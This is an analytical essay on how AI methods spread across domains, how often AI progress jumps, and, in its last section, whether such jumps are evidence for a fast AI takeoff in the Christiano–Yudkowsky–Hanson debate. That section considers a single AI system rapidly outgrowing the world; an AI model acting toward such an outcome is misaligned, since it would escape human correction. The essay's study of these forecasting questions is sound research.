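A method's invention date here is the year somebody first published it in a form close to the one that later won. The date of its first clear success is the year it first beat the best systems of other kinds on a public test or in an open contest. A win in another domain must meet the same standard there, but the winning program may have other new parts as well. General use begins when most leading systems in the domain contain the method.

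By these rules, convolutional networks had an incubation period of 23 years, from the digit readers of 1989 to AlexNet in 2012. The period was one year for Monte Carlo tree search, from Crazy Stone in 2006 to MoGo in 2007, and zero for transformers, because the 2017 paper that introduced them also reported a record result in machine translation.

The table gives six later wins for each method, with the year of its first clear success at the top.

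| Convolutional networks (2012) | Monte Carlo tree search (2007) | Transformers (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2013 | General game playing, 2007 | Language understanding, 2018 |
| Face verification, 2014 | Amazons, 2008 | Speech recognition, 2019 |
| Segmentation, 2014 | Hex, 2009 | Image classification, 2020 |
| Go, 2015 | Settlers of Catan, 2009 | Protein structure, 2020 |
| Mammograms, 2016 | Chess, 2017 | Weather, 2022 |
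| Optical flow, 2017 | Planning chemical syntheses, 2018 | Camera geometry, 2025 |
| **Median transfer: 2.5 years** | **2 years** | **3 years** |

In general game playing, programs receive only a game's rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the 2007 contest with tree search. Alpha–beta programs had led in the board games Amazons and Hex. By the time transformers reached speech and images, they were mostly beating other neural networks.

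The median over all 18 wins is 2.5 years, but it is a poor forecast for a new domain because the table includes only domains where the method won, most of them famous. Adding six domains that are still waiting would raise the median to 3.5 years. Adding 18 would raise it to nine or more, and I don't know of any count of how many domains are still waiting.

The split between incubation and transfer is also partly arbitrary. Convolutional networks were already used to read bank cheques in the 1990s. If their first clear success is dated to 1998 instead of 2012, incubation falls from 23 years to nine and each transfer delay grows by 14 years, so the delay for object detection becomes 15 years instead of one. Invention dates could also be set earlier, since random playouts were used in Go in 1993 and attention was used in translation in 2014.

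Uptake time varied most, depending on who had to switch. It was about a year in the ImageNet contest and a little over two at the European weather centre, while breast screening programmes are still running large trials after ten. Hospitals have more reason to be cautious than contestants because a poor method could harm patients.

### Wissner-Gross on algorithms and datasets

Convolutional networks might have taken so long to spread because they lacked data. In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that this was the usual pattern. For six well-known advances, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset.

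| Year | Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Speech recognition | 10 | 3 |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 14 | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 17 | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | 20 | 1 |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet photographs | 25 | 4 |
| 2015 | DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 23 | 2 |
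| | Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that useful algorithms often lie unused in the literature until somebody assembles the right data.

His only stated selection rule is that these were the "most publicized" advances of the previous thirty years, which allows many other choices. Monte Carlo tree search in Go would have been a reasonable seventh case, and it needed no dataset. Its algorithm was one year old, so including it would lower the average algorithm age to 15.7 years.

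An algorithm's age also depends on which earlier method it is dated from. GoogLeNet used a kind of network from 1989, but it also used dropout, which was about two years old. The algorithm was newer than the dataset if it is dated from dropout. *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure* (2025) calls access to data the primary catalyst of AI's advances but also credits dropout for part of the ImageNet result.

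Some of the datasets were probably not bottlenecks. The Atari "dataset" is software that lets a program generate its own data by playing the games. Deep Blue had a library of 700,000 grandmaster games, but it also had 480 special-purpose chess chips, which seem a more likely reason for its win.

The speech example is wrong. Wissner-Gross describes it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, achieved with recordings of newspaper articles and other texts. Recognisers did not match professional transcribers on telephone calls until 2016, and Microsoft says it is still working towards human-level recognition of unconstrained conversation. Removing the example hardly changes the averages, which become 19.8 and 2.6 years.

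Even a perfect list would not show that new datasets cause breakthroughs. Researchers often build a dataset because a problem has started to look solvable, and they regularly replace old benchmarks, so most breakthroughs would come soon after the release of some dataset, whatever had been holding them back. His comparison does show that old ideas can take a long time to succeed, but it is weak evidence that a lack of data caused the delay.

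### How AI methods spread through the sciences

Counts of published papers cover far more domains than a list of famous wins, although they measure use rather than success. In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, Dolan and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 80 million papers for AI terms. The share containing one grew about thirteenfold from 1985 to 2022, to nearly 9 percent. It rose in all 20 fields they examined, and growth was already accelerating before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

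Duede and colleagues also found that AI papers quickly became more evenly spread across each field's journals over the last decade. However, the content of these papers became more like that of AI papers in computer science and less like that of other papers in their own field.

An abstract can mention AI even if the research didn't use it, for example when a philosopher criticises AI. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) tried to separate discussion of AI from its actual use by having a language model extract the research methods from each abstract. Across 227 million works in 46 fields, the use of AI as a method grew exponentially after 2015, though the timing varied by field. It was concentrated in a few topics with strong ties to computer science.

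For deep learning alone, *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) dates the earliest paper in its natural-science sample to 2009 and reports steady yearly growth from 2012. So some scientists were trying deep networks at about the time of AlexNet, and broader growth in AI methods followed roughly three years later. That fits the transfer delays in the table fairly well.

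The availability of data seems to affect where AI methods spread. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences to find out why AI use was concentrated in certain topics. Funding priority and a topic's original impact had almost no relation to AI use, while the availability of data appeared to be a major factor. This supports a version of Wissner-Gross's idea better than his own six cases do, because the researchers did not pick the topics by their success.

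*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counted papers that used or fine-tuned a foundation model (a large pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks). Their share of publications rose from 0.06 percent in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2024, growing about 50 percent a year. The share reached 38 percent in linguistics and 4.3 percent in engineering. Counting citations instead of use would have overstated adoption by 160 percent over the last five years, which helps explain why published estimates differ so much.

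The models in these papers were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry, 5.8 in materials science and 6.0 in physics. In 2024, the average newly built model was 6.9 times larger than the average model that scientists adopted. Trišović and colleagues consider cost and technical difficulty plausible reasons for this. Some of the lag may be harmless, since a laboratory may need only an image network from 2015 to count cells, and some may reflect the time it takes to write and publish papers.

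### Chess on old computers

Given these delays, a method might have been able to win earlier than it did. Chess allows a fairly direct test of this, because a modern program can be run at the speed of an old computer.

In a 2020 experiment, Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function, played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. The slower versions searched fewer positions per game, and benchmarks of old processors linked each speed to a year.

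| Hardware | Approximate rating of Stockfish 8 (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Home computer, 2019 | 3,400 |
| Pentium II at 300 MHz, 1997 | 3,000 |
| 486 at 100 MHz, 1994 | 2,850 |

The last rating is about Kasparov's level in 1997, when he lost to Deep Blue. So with the right program, a home computer from 1994 could have played at that level three years before IBM's supercomputer did. The largest gap between old and modern programs was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. A second version of the experiment in 2021 gave different numbers but supported a similar overall conclusion.

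A gap in which enough computation is available but programs do not use it well is called a *hardware overhang*. The estimate is rough because Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory in these games, which almost no 486 owner had. The overhang also shrank on still slower machines, because no program can do much when it searches very few positions.

Developing a program takes far more computation than running it. Stockfish's developers test small changes over tens of thousands of games. In 2021 benchmarks, a recent processor searched about 71 million positions a second, while a Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200. At the same number of positions per game, a test that takes the newer processor one day would take the Pentium more than 31 years. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but could hardly have found all its improvements through such tests.

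The unused potential in chess also owed little to methods from other domains. Stockfish 8 was a refined descendant of the programs it beat and used the same basic search. Leela, which evaluates positions with a large neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach 3,000 Elo on the slow hardware. Evidently, specialists can miss ten years' worth of progress that their own field's methods make possible.

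Improvements of this size have also occurred outside chess. In the six fields that Grace studied in 2013, better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, according to AI Impacts. MIT News reports that for large problems, 43 percent of the algorithm families in one survey improved at least as fast per year as hardware did under Moore's law. That survey measured guaranteed worst-case speed, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the programs ran in practice.

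### What the methods were waiting for

A method may reach a domain late because data is missing, computers are too slow, the method needs adapting, or nobody has tried it. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one factor and seeing whether the method then outperforms existing ones. Few have done this on purpose, but some experiments come close.

The clearest cases of delay from insufficient computation are in segmentation and language, where the winning designs performed worse than older systems when built on smaller networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that some algorithmic innovations have larger effects at larger scales, so small experiments can miss them.

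Missing data held back optical flow, but only in part, because the clear win in 2017 also needed warping, borrowed from the hand-built programs.

The effects of data and computation are hard to separate in the 23-year incubation of convolutional networks, because both became available over the same years and AlexNet used plenty of each. *AI Generations* (2025) attributes the early stalls of neural networks to a lack of both large datasets and specialised hardware. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likewise credits the revival to growth in both data and computation.

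The slowest transfers in the table, to chemistry, chess and camera geometry, all involved heavy adaptation. Tree search with random playouts judges sharp tactical positions in chess badly, and AlphaZero succeeded by replacing the playouts with a self-trained network. The chemistry program needed networks trained on millions of known reactions to suggest sensible steps. Both count as the spread of Monte Carlo tree search, but their networks, which made up half of each program, did not exist in 2007.

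Neglect is the most interesting cause because it means an easy improvement was available. Weather forecasting is the best candidate, since Keisler came close to the conventional models in 2022 with so few resources. But other groups had been training coarser weather networks since about 2018, so the delay was probably only a few years. The off-the-shelf image features of March 2014 are a similar case, with a delay of about a year and a half, because anyone could have tried something like them soon after AlexNet.

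I suspect neglect mostly explains short delays. Once a method has a famous success, many people look for other uses, so if it still hasn't reached a domain ten years later, something other than attention is usually missing. Before the famous success, neglect can last much longer, as it did with Gobble's random playouts.

### Since general language models

Language models have made it much quicker to try AI in a new domain. A researcher can describe a task to ChatGPT in an afternoon, without collecting training data or designing a network. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) attributes the rapid integration of AI into scientific practice to this direct access. Hao and colleagues found that the number of AI papers and the number of researchers using AI grew faster after 2022 than in the preceding deep learning era, though they call their results for the recent period preliminary. In Trišović and colleagues'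 data, use of closed models, many of them very large language models, grew by 423 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 percent for open models.

Some uses of AI in research are not the spread of a method in the sense used here. *Quo Vadis?* puts AI-assisted writing at up to 22 percent in computer science by September 2024, but using a chatbot to edit an abstract does not improve the research methods behind it.

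The evidence is mixed on how quickly general-purpose methods overtake specialized ones. The practice of training models to reason at length spread from ordinary mathematics and programming to theorem proving in less than a year. But four years after ChatGPT's release, language models probably still trail the best rule-based program at NetHack, and they remain weak at protein structure prediction.

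Comparing median delays would make newer methods appear to spread faster, because their slow transfers have not happened yet. A method that first succeeded in late 2022, for example, cannot yet have a recorded delay longer than four years. Counting wins within a fixed period avoids this bias. Within four years of their first clear success, convolutional networks had won in five of their six domains in the table, and Monte Carlo tree search and transformers had each won in four. A similar count for language models would need a list of domains chosen before anyone knew where they would win.

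## How many jumps trace to the arrival of a new method

To find out how many of AI's sudden gains came from new methods, one has to start with a list of jumps and look for the cause of each, because following a method from domain to domain only shows how far it spread. The best-known list covers technology in general and contains very little AI.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts gathered candidate cases from its own researchers, online searches and outside suggestions, some of which responded to a bounty it offered in 2015. It studied 21 cases, from ship sizes to syphilis treatment, and looked for measures with usable historical data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The percentages below use 38.

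Ten events produced a large robust discontinuity, meaning a clear departure worth more than a century of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC)
- the steamship Great Eastern (1858)
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866)
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon (1918)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919)
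- the George Washington Bridge (1931)
- nuclear weapons (1945)
- the intercontinental missile (1957)
- a ceramic superconductor (1987)

Five more events produced moderate robust discontinuities, each worth between ten and a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events produced jumps of more than ten years, but in trends too noisy or short for the jumps to mean much.

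Four of the ten large cases resemble the arrival of an outside method. Telegraph cables and an aeroplane beat ships across the Atlantic, and a missile later beat aeroplanes. Grace explains how the arrival of a new method can turn gradual progress into a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919. By then, sixteen years of improvement had made them about four times as fast as the best liner, and all of that improvement entered the record in one day.

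The other six cases have little in common. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, while the Great Eastern seems to have been so large mainly because its designer wanted it to be.

Only two of the trends, ImageNet errors and chess ratings, concern AI, and neither contains a discontinuity. Two trends are too few to tell whether AI progress is unusually smooth. The ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet in a fast-moving field, because a measure that normally doubles every year would have to grow about 2,000-fold in one year to end up ten years ahead.

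### From suggested cases to a base rate

In the survey, 32 percent of trends had at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it picked trends that looked likely to contain one. People who suggest cases for a project about discontinuities also tend to think of technologies known for sudden jumps, such as the atomic bomb.

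The forecaster Nuño Sempere had met the same problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, where he warned that he had noticed the Great Eastern because it was surprising. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he therefore took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

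Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article, so his "big" is a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust". He guessed that a third of his big cases would meet the stricter standard, which leaves four in 50, or 8 percent.

A member of the AI Impacts project pointed out in the comments that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies, which allows a small check on that guess. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big discontinuities, and three of those seven had passed the full test. Multiplying 24 percent by three sevenths gives about 10 percent. The agreement with the guess is encouraging, but with seven cases it could easily be luck.

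The answer also depends on how broad a "technology" is. Sempere's list includes both robotics and condoms, and a broad field has more places for a jump to occur. AI is about as broad as a field can be. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to 30 percent, but says the adjustment wasn't principled.

### Catalogues closer to AI

Grace's 2013 study covered six areas of algorithms: logic solvers, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and related optimisation, and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth. For example, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. The study predates most of deep learning's effects.

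Measurements of progress in SAT solvers give an unusually direct example of selection bias. In competitions, the solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, but surveys that used problems chosen afterwards showed significantly faster progress. Both covered the same field, so the way people picked the problems probably accounts for much of the difference.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, avoided hand-picking by taking 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from a public database. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The team then took every record curve with at least five entries over at least a year, 1,079 in all, and had a program group them by shape:

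| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43 |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35 |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22 |

So bursts after a flat stretch are common, but a burst in this sense is much weaker than a discontinuity. The program stretched every curve to the same height, so a gain of two points can look the same as a gain of forty. The database also held only about a third of the record results the team estimated to exist, and a few missing entries can make steady progress look sudden. Some benchmarks contributed several curves, one for each scoring metric.

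Ott and colleagues did not trace the bursts to causes, but they saw a slight cluster of large improvements in language tasks around 2018 and 2019, when pretrained transformers became dominant. They also describe convolutional networks spreading from vision to text classification, and transformers later spreading from language to vision.

Some flat stretches in scores reflect the test more than the programs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set are the most consistent predictors of saturation, which is when scores no longer separate the best models. Keeping the test questions private did not systematically reduce saturation once the researchers accounted for age. If a new test replaces a saturated one, differences that the old test could not measure may appear all at once.

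*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks the number of active research ideas in computer science over 36 years and finds waves after AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. Each wave raised the ceiling on active ideas before activity fell back, although the last is too recent to judge. This rougher evidence supports the idea that a few methods reorganised the field, but it doesn't measure how well the methods worked.

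### One new design and years of smooth progress

The transformer may account for much more progress than its first results suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes had reduced the computation needed to train language models. By an earlier estimate, reaching the same performance took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012.

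The team first removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had each reduced the computation needed by less than half. Their effects also overlapped, since multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from a recurrent network, gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but the combined reduction was 7.9-fold.

Then they trained recurrent networks and transformers of several sizes, and the gap widened with scale. At an easy performance target the transformer needed about 8 times less computation, and at a harder one 29 times less. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

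| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network to early transformer | 352× | 72 |
| Better split of computation between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12 |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100 |

Logarithms are the right way to divide the credit because the gains multiply. The transformer's share, for instance, is ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360, or 0.72.

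The 72 percent figure is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. If the earlier estimate is right and the difference is unrelated to the transformer, the transformer's share drops to 59 percent, still more than half.

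A list of jumps can understate how much a new method mattered. A method whose advantage grows with computation gives a modest gain when it arrives and further gains with each larger model. In a record of yearly results, those later gains look like steady progress. BERT was only about four months ahead of the trend on SQuAD, but that figure leaves out whatever the transformer contributed afterwards.

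### Tests for acceleration since 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rises by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. Either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

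Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more careful test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each one predicted the later part. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures, and two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described it best. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The three measures that sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training.

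The first reasoning models were only slightly ahead of the trend. In Epoch AI's data, the best earlier score was 132.3, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.4 that September. That put o1-mini less than five months ahead at 6 points a year, Epoch AI's rate for other models, and between two and three months ahead at 8 points a year.

The change in slope had the larger effect. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, so after two years they would be 16 points above the old line, which is more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Grace noticed something similar in older technologies. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends in the AI Impacts survey, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

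Epoch AI does not credit this acceleration to a single invention. Around the same time, developers spent more computation on each answer, used more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning.

### The chess ratings of 2008

A 2008 jump in computer chess ratings is easy to attribute, wrongly, to a new method. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other. Its top rating usually rose steadily, but in 2008 it jumped by four years' worth of progress. Deep Rybka 3, a new version of the leading program, had just taken first place, which made it look as if its author had found something new.

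But the association had also changed its computers. Every program ran on a 1.2 GHz machine with 256 megabytes of memory until 2008, when some moved to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 gigabytes. Nobody could have distinguished the two causes using the Swedish list alone.

A passage from Grace's 2013 study, quoted by AI Impacts, compares the Swedish list with two other rating lists that had kept their hardware the same. Those two lists also recorded a large jump when the new Rybka appeared, so the program really was much better. The Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points, which is also how much the average program on the Swedish list gained at that time. That is about what one would expect if the new machine had raised the rating of every program that ran on it.

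Chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over the long run. At that rate, the 120 points from hardware equal 2.4 years of progress, more than half of the four-year jump. Rybka's improvement explains the rest, and neither cause was a method from another domain.

### Fourteen jumps and their causes

The table sorts 14 well-known AI results by the four causes of a jump described earlier: an *outside method*, an *inside invention*, *computation* and *effort*. It adds a fifth, a *change of metric*, which means that part of the jump came from how performance was measured. The order of causes for each result is a judgement, least certain for ImageNet, where the contest results do not separate the network's contribution from the hardware's.

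The last two columns use different definitions of arrival. The strict definition counts a jump only if an outside method was the main cause and hand-built systems had led until then. The loose one counts any jump where a general-purpose method new to the leading systems explains a noticeable part of the gain, regardless of where the method was invented or what it replaced.

| Result | Jump (years) | Causes, largest first | Strict | Loose |
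|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, tree search, 2007 | 8 | Inside invention, computation | No | Yes |
| Chess, Swedish list, 2008 | 4 | Computation, inside invention | No | No |
| ImageNet, AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 6 | Inside invention, computation | No | Yes |
| Object detection, R-CNN, 2013 | Just under 5 | Outside method, inside invention | Yes | Yes |
| Limit poker, CFR+, 2014 | 2.5 | Inside invention, computation | No | No |
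| Go, AlphaGo, 2016 | 3 to 4 | Outside method, effort, computation | No | Yes |
| Translation, neural systems, 2016 | 2 | Inside invention, outside method | No | Yes |
| Chess, AlphaZero, 2017 | 1 to 2 | Outside method, computation | Yes | Yes |
| SQuAD, BERT, 2018 | 0.3 | Outside method, computation | No | Yes |
| SWAG, BERT, 2018 | No earlier trend | Change of metric, outside method | No | Yes |
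| Protein structure, AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 5 to 7 | Inside invention, outside method, effort | No | Yes |
| Weather, GraphCast, 2022 | Under 3 | Outside method | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's index, reasoning models, 2024 | Under 0.5 | Inside invention, computation | No | Yes |
| Theorem proving, miniF2F, 2025 | 2 | Outside method, computation | No | Yes |

Three of the 14 jumps are arrivals by the strict definition and 12 by the loose one. Most of the difference comes from whether the old leaders count as hand-built and what counts as an outside method. AlphaGo fails the strict test only because the programs it beat already used tree search, and BERT and the theorem provers fail for similar reasons. Dropping the requirement that the old leaders be hand-built would add these three and bring the count to six. AlexNet would make it seven if reading handwritten digits were a separate domain from recognising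 photographs, because convolutional networks would then be an outside method.

One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes AlphaGo as a sudden increase in investment more than a technological discontinuity. DeepMind's own tests suggest that investment was not the only cause, since removing the two networks lowered the program's rating by more than 1,400 Elo points on the same machine.

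None of the central estimates reaches the ten-year threshold. AlexNet and tree search in Go would pass it with a slightly different baseline, and so would theorem proving if one measured the logarithm of its failure rate. The table therefore contains no clear discontinuity, but on these figures the arrival of general-purpose methods explains many jumps.

Jumps that came with the arrival of a new method also weren't larger than the others. Six measured results count as arrivals if the old leaders need not be hand-built, and their median jump is about 2.5 years, compared with about 4 for the other seven. The measures are too different for that gap to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that imported methods cause the biggest jumps.

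### What the count leaves out

These 14 results are in the table because they are famous or because somebody measured them, and people tend to write about sudden wins by new methods. The table leaves out new methods that brought little or no jump when they arrived, such as FlowNet in optical flow, GPT in language understanding and DeepFace on celebrity photographs.

Because the table leaves out methods that arrived without causing a jump, it gives some idea of how many jumps trace to an arrival but not of how often an arrival causes a jump, which a forecaster would need to know. Suppose 100 methods enter new domains and ten of them cause a jump, while two other jumps come from faster computers. Then ten of the 12 jumps, or 83 percent, trace to an arrival, although only 10 percent of arrivals cause a jump.

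It can support the more limited claim that general-purpose methods usually contributed to jumps in famous AI records. Those jumps seldom came from replacing a hand-built system with a finished method from elsewhere while changing little else. Weather forecasting is the closest example.

A better count would use randomly chosen cases instead of famous ones. A researcher could, for example, sample 50 of Ott and colleagues' 241 bursts, check for missing results, and read the papers behind each burst to see where the winning method came from. Doing the same for 50 smooth curves would show how often a new method arrived without a burst.

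## Whether these jumps are evidence for fast takeoff

If a general method could overtake decades of specialised work on Go in a few years, a more general AI might overtake human work in most fields at once. People have argued over this inference since AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017. Whether it holds depends on what counts as a fast takeoff, and on whether the jumps would have been just as likely if general AI were to arrive gradually.

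### Fast, slow and discontinuous

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or growth of 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano is the best-known defender of the gradual view, but he gives fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

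The speed of takeoff matters for planning. In a slow takeoff, governments and laboratories can study AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and correct their mistakes. A fast takeoff requires any safety method to be ready before anyone can test it on such systems.

Christiano's test measures AI's effects, and these can lag behind its abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and Christiano's main opponent in this debate, expects regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy until there is a far stronger system that doesn't need permission. Economic output would then give little warning of that system, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly.

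Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, while a single smooth curve can be fast if it is steep enough. Suppose output doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and 1, and so on. This growth has no jumps, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. But the one-year doubling starts only two years after the four-year doubling ends, and the infinite series of doublings takes 32 years in total.

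### How much the jumps should change a forecast

A jump is evidence for fast takeoff only if it is more probable in a world heading for fast takeoff than in one heading for slow takeoff. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | fast) ÷ P(evidence | slow)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The starting probability of fast takeoff is Christiano's one third, or odds of 0.5, and the other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a record with a dozen famous jumps, most of them equal to a few years of progress, has a probability of 0.9 if takeoff will be fast and 0.75 if it will be slow. The ratio is then 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.6 and the probability of fast takeoff from 33 to 37.5 percent. The change is small because small research fields can jump whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

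None of the central estimates for the 14 jumps reached ten years, which favours slow takeoff. Suppose that, given the jumps, this result has a probability of 0.6 under fast takeoff and 0.8 under slow takeoff. Multiplying this likelihood ratio of 0.75 by the earlier one gives 0.9, which lowers the probability of fast takeoff to 31 percent. Nobody knows these inputs well enough to be sure whether the record raises or lowers that probability.

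Applying the ratio of 1.2 once for each jump would be a mistake because the jumps were not independent. Fourteen applications would multiply the odds by almost 13 and wrongly raise the probability to 87 percent. Many of the jumps came from the same wave of neural networks running on graphics processors, and after AlexNet, another success for convolutional networks was much less surprising in either world.

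A large jump in a crowded, economically important field would be stronger evidence. If such a jump had a probability of 0.4 under fast takeoff and 0.1 under slow takeoff, seeing one would raise the probability of fast takeoff from one third to two thirds. Much of the debate has been about whether Go, or any other recorded jump, comes close to meeting this description.

### Yudkowsky's case from Go

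In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which an AI improves its own design and quickly outgrows everything else. Hanson expected gradual progress that depended on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on components from many specialised companies.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for fast takeoff. The program played better than its predecessor without drawing on centuries of human knowledge about Go. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two, and a single laboratory built it without waiting for a market in specialised components. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional on equal terms to being far stronger than any human. This happened without the self-improvement that Yudkowsky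 had thought would drive a fast takeoff.

He later added an argument about precursors, which Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes. An AI system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of a system with all 20. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo without its two networks was weaker than existing programs, which supports this point.

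AlphaGo Zero didn't need people's knowledge of how to play Go, but it still used their knowledge of how to build Go programs, which weakens the argument about discarded knowledge. It used no human games, but it kept a form of tree search, which Go programmers had spent years developing. DeepMind also already knew from the original AlphaGo that neural networks and tree search worked well together.

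In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo saw the same pattern in OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple general design beat specialised systems and then improved greatly with size. With hindsight, he put GPT-3 a year or two ahead of everyone else, which is a valuable lead for a company but much too short to count as a discontinuity.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was another general tool in a long series. Computers already had simple, superhuman methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. These methods work in many fields, but they had not brought machines close to broad human-level ability. He expected a broad AI to need complicated combinations of such tools, in which the details would matter more than any one design. The foom debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world at most of the tasks in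 an economy. A program that played one board game was weak evidence about that.

Hanson often puts the question in terms of lumpiness. Issawiki's *Lumpiness* explains that progress is lumpy if a few innovations matter a great deal, and smooth if it consists of many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that seeing big, lumpy innovations greatly improve a system could change his view of intelligence.

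Hanson's doubts about general tools have held up poorly. In 2017 he estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries. Less than ten years later, individual language models can write software, prove theorems and design proteins, and they are all based on the transformer, an architecture originally designed for translation.

The transformer is also a good candidate for the kind of lump he asked for, although much of its advantage appeared only as models grew. This record therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that general methods are powerful more than his claim that their gains come suddenly.

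### Christiano's argument from investment

Christiano accepts that Go programs improved unusually fast. In 2021 his best guess was that AlphaGo Zero had been about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, compared with three or four years for the 2016 AlphaGo. The lead grew because DeepMind's programs kept improving quickly after passing the best humans. But he denies that this counts against the gradual view. He argues that few people had worked on Go programs and there was little money in them, so a well-funded team could find large improvements that nobody had looked for.

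This effect can be strong. Suppose two people work on a problem, and a company then assigns 20 people to it for two years. The company puts in 40 person-years, which the original two would have needed two decades to match. The same 20 people would add only 0.2 percent to the yearly effort of an industry that employs 10,000.

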